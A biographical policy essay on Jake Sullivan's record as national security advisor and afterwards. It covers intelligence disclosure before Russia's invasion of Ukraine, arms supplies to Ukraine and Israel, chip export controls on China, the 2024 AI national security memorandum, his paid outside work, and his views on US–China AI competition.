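Sullivan said in The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks ‘a lot’ about what ‘we could’ve done differently’* (2025) that officials had learned "a lot of lessons" about how they could have run the withdrawal from Afghanistan differently, but that the United States was "unequivocally" better off out of the war.

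### Ukraine: publishing the intelligence

On 23 January 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's borders, the State Department ordered the families of American diplomats in Kyiv to leave. On 11 February Sullivan urged Americans to leave Ukraine and warned that the military would not evacuate them once an invasion began.

American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Biden chose to publish much of the intelligence in the hope of uniting allies and exposing any pretext before Russia could use it. Governments usually keep such intelligence secret to protect sources and avoid embarrassment if the prediction is wrong. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had also made many governments wary of such warnings.

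Sullivan became one of the main public voices of this policy. In mid-January he accused Russia of sending saboteurs to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukraine. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the claim "total disinformation". In February Sullivan said an invasion might come before the Winter Olympics ended on the 20th. Russia invaded on the 24th. Publishing the intelligence had not deterred Vladimir Putin, but it made his stated reasons for the war harder to believe and gave allies time to prepare sanctions. Sullivan had warned in December that an invasion would end Nord Stream 2, a new Russian gas pipeline to Germany. The German government halted the pipeline's approval two days before the invasion.

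### Arming Ukraine under a nuclear threat

Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight. He still had to decide how many weapons to send, how quickly, and with what limits on their use. Sending everything at once offered Ukraine the best chance of winning before Russia could recover. Adding more powerful weapons in steps would let the administration see how Russia reacted to each, but it would also give Russia time to adapt.

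The risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons seemed greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian forces were retaking territory. Sullivan told The Dartmouth that the leading intelligence officials had given Biden a "50-50 chance" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, if its lines collapsed catastrophically. The estimate applied only to a collapse, so the overall chance of nuclear use was lower, but the risk would rise if Ukraine achieved the breakthrough it wanted.

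Sullivan says the administration took the warning seriously but kept supplying weapons. American officials raised the danger with allies, China and India, and with Russia directly. According to press reports, Sullivan also imposed limits on firing Western weapons into Russian territory and privately advised Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, not to try to retake Crimea or attack the bridge that links it to Russia. The limits are well established, but the reports of his private advice seem to rest on unnamed officials, as does a report that in March 2024 he told Ukraine to stop attacking targets in Russia, even with its own weapons, because of the effect on oil prices.

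Critics argued that the Biden administration's caution in arming Ukraine gave Russia time. The administration held back advanced tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range missiles, then agreed to each months or years later. It did not let Ukraine fire the long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024. The economist Anders Åslund wrote that an essay Sullivan published in late 2023 showed a government "in denial about Ukraine".

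Sullivan answered that stocks, training and manpower had limited Ukraine more than any lack of will in Washington. The argument about stocks was strongest for artillery shells. In July 2023, with ordinary shells running short, Biden approved cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave some unexploded, bypassing a legal ban on transferring types with a failure rate above one per cent. Sullivan defended the choice by saying that Ukraine would be using them on its own land. Training mattered most for the F-16s, because pilots and mechanics needed many months of instruction. In January 2025, he said Ukraine was still acutely short of soldiers and recommended that Kyiv mobilise more.

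Washington limited where Ukraine could fire weapons it already had mainly to avoid escalation, not because of these shortages. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Washington lifted the limits, which critics take as proof that the fear was exaggerated. But the situation the intelligence officials had warned about, a collapse of the Russian army, had not arisen by then. Moving in steps may have kept the risk low, but a faster supply might have been just as safe.

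Other critics thought Washington should have pursued a settlement earlier. Putin proposed a ceasefire in early 2024, and Sullivan told Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign-policy adviser, that the United States would not discuss one without Ukraine. Sullivan later said he had told Trump's incoming team that oil sanctions, more weapons and money from frozen Russian assets were meant to "tee you up" for diplomacy with leverage. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military involvement abroad, replied that most serious observers saw Ukraine's bargaining position getting worse each year. When Sullivan left office, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine.

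### Gaza: the essay and the first weeks

On 2 October 2023 Sullivan finished "The Sources of American Power", an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In it he described the Middle East as quieter than it had been for decades and wrote that the administration had "de-escalated crises in Gaza". Five days later Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The print edition had already gone to press, but Sullivan's passage on the region was changed before the essay appeared online.

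Sullivan deserves little blame for being surprised, since Israel's own intelligence services missed the attack. Removing his judgment from the online version was less wise, because readers could still find it in print.

After the attack, Biden could support Israel's campaign without conditions, attach conditions to American weapons, or press publicly for an early ceasefire. He chose to stay close to Netanyahu in public and argue with him in private. Supporters thought this would discourage Iran and Hezbollah from joining the war and give Washington more influence over how Israel fought. Opponents thought Washington would have little influence if Israel could count on the weapons anyway.

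Sullivan defended US policy on the war in Gaza, telling CNN on 15 October 2023 that the United States was working with Israel to get water, medicine and food to innocent Palestinians and protect them from bombardment. Two weeks later he rejected calls for a ceasefire and warned that even a humanitarian pause to free hostages could benefit Hamas. By the time he left office, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 46,000 deaths.

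### Weapons and internal dissent

In May 2024, Biden said he would not supply Israel with offensive weapons for an all-out assault on Rafah, where more than a million civilians were sheltering (Miller and Madhani, 2024, *Biden on halting weapons to Middle East*). He had also held back a shipment of heavy bombs. Israel went into Rafah in stages, and most other American weapons kept arriving.

Sullivan told The Dartmouth that Biden had not felt comfortable stopping deliveries in 2024 because Israel was under attack from Yemen, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Gaza and Iran. His account explains Biden's decision but does not show whether Sullivan recommended it.

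Reports about how Sullivan treated dissent are directly relevant to whether he fulfilled his duty to run a fair process. In December 2023 Samantha Power, who ran the government's aid agency, and Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the United Nations, reportedly began to question Biden's closeness to Netanyahu in private. Sullivan reportedly kept them out of meetings on Gaza until they stopped. If that is true, he was denying Biden advice from the officials who knew most about hunger and diplomatic isolation. The account seems to depend on unnamed officials, and the NSC records that could be used to check it are still closed. Another report alleged that Sullivan and Brett McGurk, his Middle East coordinator, privately questioned whether images of starving children in Gaza were real. Sullivan denied it.

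### The ceasefire and his change of position

Biden announced a three-phase ceasefire plan in May 2024, but Israel and Hamas did not agree to a deal until January 2025, after Trump's incoming envoy had joined the final talks. The ceasefire took effect the day before Biden left office. Sullivan has stressed that his successors inherited a working truce, with hostages being released and aid entering Gaza. Israel resumed the war in March, before the two sides had negotiated the planned permanent end to the fighting.

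Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman under Biden, later described Netanyahu on camera as the main obstacle to ceasefires during the war. J. The Jewish News of Northern California reported an exchange in which the secretary of state warned Netanyahu that Israel would be fighting for decades, and Netanyahu allegedly agreed. If senior American officials saw Netanyahu this way in 2024, they had a stronger reason to use weapons as leverage than Sullivan's explanation allows.

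In August 2025 Sullivan told *The Bulwark*'s podcast that he now supported withholding weapons from Israel. He had already told members of Congress privately that voting to do so was "a totally credible position", according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). Jewish Insider's *Jake Sullivan says he now supports withholding weapons from Israel* (2025) quoted his four reasons: Israel no longer faced the same regional threats, it had walked away from a ceasefire without negotiating seriously, Gaza was in a full-blown famine, and no serious military objectives remained.

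Critics called him a hypocrite. Middle East Eye's *Biden advisor ridiculed for saying he supports withholding arms to Israel* complained that he had tied an embargo to the ceasefire rather than to famine or the death toll, though he had included famine among his reasons. Shaw (2026), in *Jake Sullivan Cashes In on the Corporate Speaking Circuit*, contrasted his new position with his 15 months defending arms supplies for a campaign that a United Nations commission has since called genocide. Student protesters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interrupted him over the same record in November 2026.

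The broken ceasefire is the clearest difference between 2024 and 2025. Monitors warned of famine while Sullivan was still in office, and the regional threat had shrunk before he left. Israel and Hezbollah agreed to a ceasefire in November 2024. The next month, Sullivan took questions about Syria as rebels closed in on Damascus (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the 2024 Reagan National Defense Forum*, 2024). In January 2025 the administration still notified Congress of a plan to sell Israel about $8 billion more in weapons.

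## China, chips and AI: from the White House to Harvard, 2021–2026

While the wars took up much of Sullivan's time, he also helped change what American technology China could buy. The dispute was mostly about AI chips, which companies link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia and other American firms design the best ones, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and the machines in those factories come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government can therefore restrict a Chinese company's access even to chips that never pass through the United States.

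### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

American export policy had followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. This was defensible because sales to China helped pay for American research, and Chinese companies that could buy slightly older American chips had less reason to develop their own.

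Sullivan (2022) abandoned that approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, delivered on 16 September 2022. He argued that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so much else depends on them. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep technology from it.

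The government had begun carrying out the policy before he spoke. In late August it told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*.

The full controls followed on 7 October. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described them as "targeted updates" in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington called them "a sweeping change" that Sullivan's speech had previewed.

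The controls work in four ways, summarised in Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. Commerce added chips above a set level of performance, and computers containing them, to the goods that need a licence for export to China. It applied the same requirement to many foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or tools, as nearly every advanced plant does. It also required licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip plant. Finally, it barred Americans from helping such plants without a licence, so American engineers servicing machines there had to stop.

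Under the performance limit, a chip needed a licence only if it combined high processing speed with very fast connections to other chips. So Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold it in China as the A800. Commerce dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

The Commerce Department wrote the rules, but Sullivan had set out their aim, and he reportedly led the talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington in January 2023. If those two countries had kept selling chipmaking tools to China, American toolmakers would have lost customers and the rules would not have slowed China much. Both governments later imposed restrictions. Sullivan had argued in "Competition Without Catastrophe" for consulting allies before restricting trade, but the United States acted first in October 2022 and persuaded the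 main allies to join afterwards.

### "Small yard, high fence"

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) placed the controls within a wider economic policy. Speaking at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 April 2023, he said that governments had trusted markets too much while American industry moved overseas. The United States made only about 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors. He argued for public investment at home, including the CHIPS and Science Act's $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, as part of the foreign policy for the middle class.

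Sullivan described the export controls as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies, with other trade left open. He rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade" and pointed out that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before. He said the aim was "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling".

Keeping the yard small is hard when the technology inside it has so many uses. The same chips can train a model for military intelligence or one for medical diagnosis. In an August 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan said that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that Washington could not enforce a rule allowing only civilian use. He also acknowledged that generative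 AI had made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". The list of controlled goods may still be short, but it now covers something that companies across much of China's economy want.

### Talking to Beijing

Sullivan met China's senior foreign-policy officials throughout this period, first Yang Jiechi and, from 2023, Wang Yi.

| Date | Place | Sullivan's part |
|---|---|---|
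| March 2021 | Anchorage | Met Yang and Wang with Secretary of State Antony Blinken |
| 6 October 2021 | Zurich | Met Yang to discuss Taiwan, trade, Hong Kong and COVID-19 |
| 14 March 2022 | Rome | Met Yang and warned against helping Russia evade sanctions |
| May 2023 | Vienna | Met Wang, three months after the US shot down a Chinese balloon |
| January 2024 | Bangkok | Met Wang over two days |
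| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Did not attend the AI talks, which an official from his staff co-led |
| 27–29 August 2024 | Beijing | Met Wang, General Zhang Youxia and President Xi Jinping |

The Beijing trip was the first by a national security advisor in eight years. Sullivan believed that intense competition with China required more contact, to keep either side from misreading the other. Chinese officials regularly complained about the export controls in these meetings, so he also had to manage some of the diplomatic damage caused by his own technology policy.

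Biden and Xi had agreed to the AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. In a speech in autumn 2024, Sullivan called the Geneva meeting "candid and constructive", but the two governments held no second round before Biden left office. They did reach one agreement related to AI when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this in 2022, but China had not. The statement required little of either side and included no means of checking compliance, but it gave later negotiators a point both countries had accepted.

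### The AI memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Sullivan presented Biden's new AI strategy to officers at the National Defense University (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He said experts disagreed widely about how AI would develop. Some thought it would keep improving exponentially and transform the world within the decade, while others expected it to level off. He had to prepare the government for both outcomes while private companies, rather than the government, developed the technology.

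The memorandum, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), fulfilled a requirement of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and its orders fall into three broad groups.

The first concerned testing. Within 180 days, the government's AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The tests would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on its own. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

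A second group of provisions in the memorandum was meant to protect the American lead in AI. Intelligence agencies had to look for foreign threats to AI companies and identify weak points in the chip supply chain. Sullivan's office had to bring agencies together to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies.

The remaining orders covered the government's own use of AI. Sullivan feared that the United States could have the best models and still lose because its agencies were slow to adopt them. The orders required agencies to make AI easier to buy and share, but also to name a chief AI officer, list their high-impact uses every year and follow rules on prohibited uses. He argued that safety rules would speed adoption, as safety standards had once let trains run faster. He told Labenz that he had used AI tools much less in office than at Harvard, and blamed slow government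 habits and legal obstacles for how little officials used them.

The memorandum came so late that most of its important deadlines fell under Trump. Even the 90-day deadline for the visa meeting fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Sullivan left office. The model tests also depended on companies agreeing to them. Sullivan said in August 2025 that Trump's administration had not discarded the memorandum.

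### The last chip rule

In the same October speech, Sullivan previewed a worldwide policy on the spread of AI. The Commerce Department issued the policy, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, about a week before the administration ended. It would have required licences for certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model runs on. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it.

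The rule was meant to close a real gap, since chips sold to a third country could end up in China or be used remotely by Chinese customers. But it limited how much computing power friendly countries could have, which might push some of them towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the rule. They said it would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

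Sullivan still defended the idea behind it. When Trump announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Sullivan told Labenz that he supported selling the two countries a limited number of chips under strict security. He did not want the United States to replace its old dependence on Gulf oil with dependence on Gulf data centres.

### Have the controls worked?

At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead in frontier AI at about six months and credited it largely to better access to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said that China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent.

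If both percentages measure the same thing, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply comes through smuggling or remote access. This strongly supports critics who say the controls leak. Smuggling breaks the rules, but while Sullivan was in office, renting time on chips in a data centre outside China generally did not, because the controls covered shipping chips, not using them remotely.

Six months is also a short lead for a policy that aimed for the largest one possible. Chips only partly explain this, since Chinese companies can also learn from American models. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the think tank that hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech, told the same forum that China steals or "distils" technology (trains a model on another model's answers). He called the race "neck and neck". China might already have caught up without the controls, but nobody can measure what the American lead would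 have been.

Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. The 4 per cent figure suggests that this push had produced few chips after four years, though output could grow quickly later. Labenz thought the controls would limit China in the short term but doubted they would if the most powerful AI arrived after 2030, because China would have had longer to build factories. Sullivan's case is therefore stronger if powerful AI comes soon, and he says he does not know whether it will.

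American companies have lost sales as well. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned on 12 November 2026, spent years courting Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling in China, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's annual revenue still rose from about $27 billion to about $130 billion in the two years after the first controls, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Losing the Chinese market to Chinese rivals in the long term would be more serious.

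Labenz raised the more alarming possibility of war, comparing the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that people who made this argument often also said the controls did not work, and that the two claims were hard to reconcile. He said he had seen no sign that China felt it had to go to war over chips. He added that China also restricts exports, including the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need. His reply deals well with the fear of war, but the magnet restrictions also show that China can harm American companies in a technology contest.

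Sullivan thought Trump's policy was inconsistent. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for denying China advanced computing power, while Trump was allowing Nvidia to sell H20 chips there.

### Harvard and paid work

Trump revoked Sullivan's security clearance on 8 February 2025. On 1 April Sullivan became the first Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order at Harvard Kennedy School, a post for practitioners rather than career academics. The school hired him to teach international and global affairs, and he is also affiliated with its Belfer Center, which studies security and technology. In November 2025 he and Jon Finer, his former deputy, started *The Long Game*, a weekly podcast about foreign-policy choices. His essay "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026.

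He also returned to advising companies and giving talks to them. Harvard Kennedy School publishes lists of its professors' outside work, and Sullivan's includes consulting for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and talks to Citadel, Siemens and a Canadian defence-industry association. The list does not show which activities he was paid for.

The journalist Donald Shaw found more detail in the financial disclosure of Sullivan's wife, Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic member of Congress from New Hampshire. Sullivan earned $560,000 in speaking fees in 2025, or about $437,000 after commissions. More than half came from three payers: $120,000 from the organisers of an investment conference in Dubai, $100,000 from the private equity firm CVC, and $75,000 from the consultancy McKinsey. House rules require members to disclose the amount of a spouse's speaking fees but only the source of the spouse's other earnings,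 so his consulting income remains unknown.

Goodlander sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and writes the annual defence bill. CVC is the majority owner of Ontic, which supplies parts for military aircraft, and McKinsey advises defence ministries. These payments go to the household of someone who helps decide defence policy. That is a fair reason for concern even if they have never influenced her work, though showing influence would take evidence of a decision that favoured one of the payers. Sullivan's outside work is at least easier to see than it was before 2020, when he left his consultancy out of his university biographies.

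New Era Capital Partners, a venture fund with Israeli and American ties, added Sullivan to its board of advisers in November 2026, along with Rob Bair, an executive at the AI company Anthropic.

### Racing and negotiating

At the end of Sullivan's time in the White House, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He named the speed at which AI would change the world, not China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. He told Labenz that transformative AI within a couple of years was not certain, but was a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for.

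Sullivan preferred to start with specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs. He took the risk of humans losing control of AI seriously, but found it "too imponderable at the moment" and thought work on nearer problems would prepare governments for it. Labenz objected that ordinary policy tools offer little help in the most extreme cases, where good leadership might matter most. Sullivan's approach depends on having time to learn from the smaller problems first.

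By October 2026 he was emphasizing the danger of competition itself more. He told the Harvard forum that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so determined to win that neither takes the necessary safety measures. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's argument that any killer robots should at least be American. This concern about racing is difficult to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead. A country that is ahead can delay a model for more testing, but a six-month lead leaves little time for that, and trying to extend it gives China another reason to hurry.

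Sullivan favours what he calls managed competition, in which the United States and China would "compete like hell" while negotiating limits on shared dangers, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. He told Labenz that he doubted any grand bargain could end the rivalry, and that changing China's government should not be an American goal. Labenz pointed out that limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

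At the forum, Sullivan said China was not yet ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how quickly companies develop the most capable models. But he expected the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. By late November they were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, according to the notice for Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). The channel would help the governments respond to an accident or misunderstanding, but it would not slow either country's development of AI.
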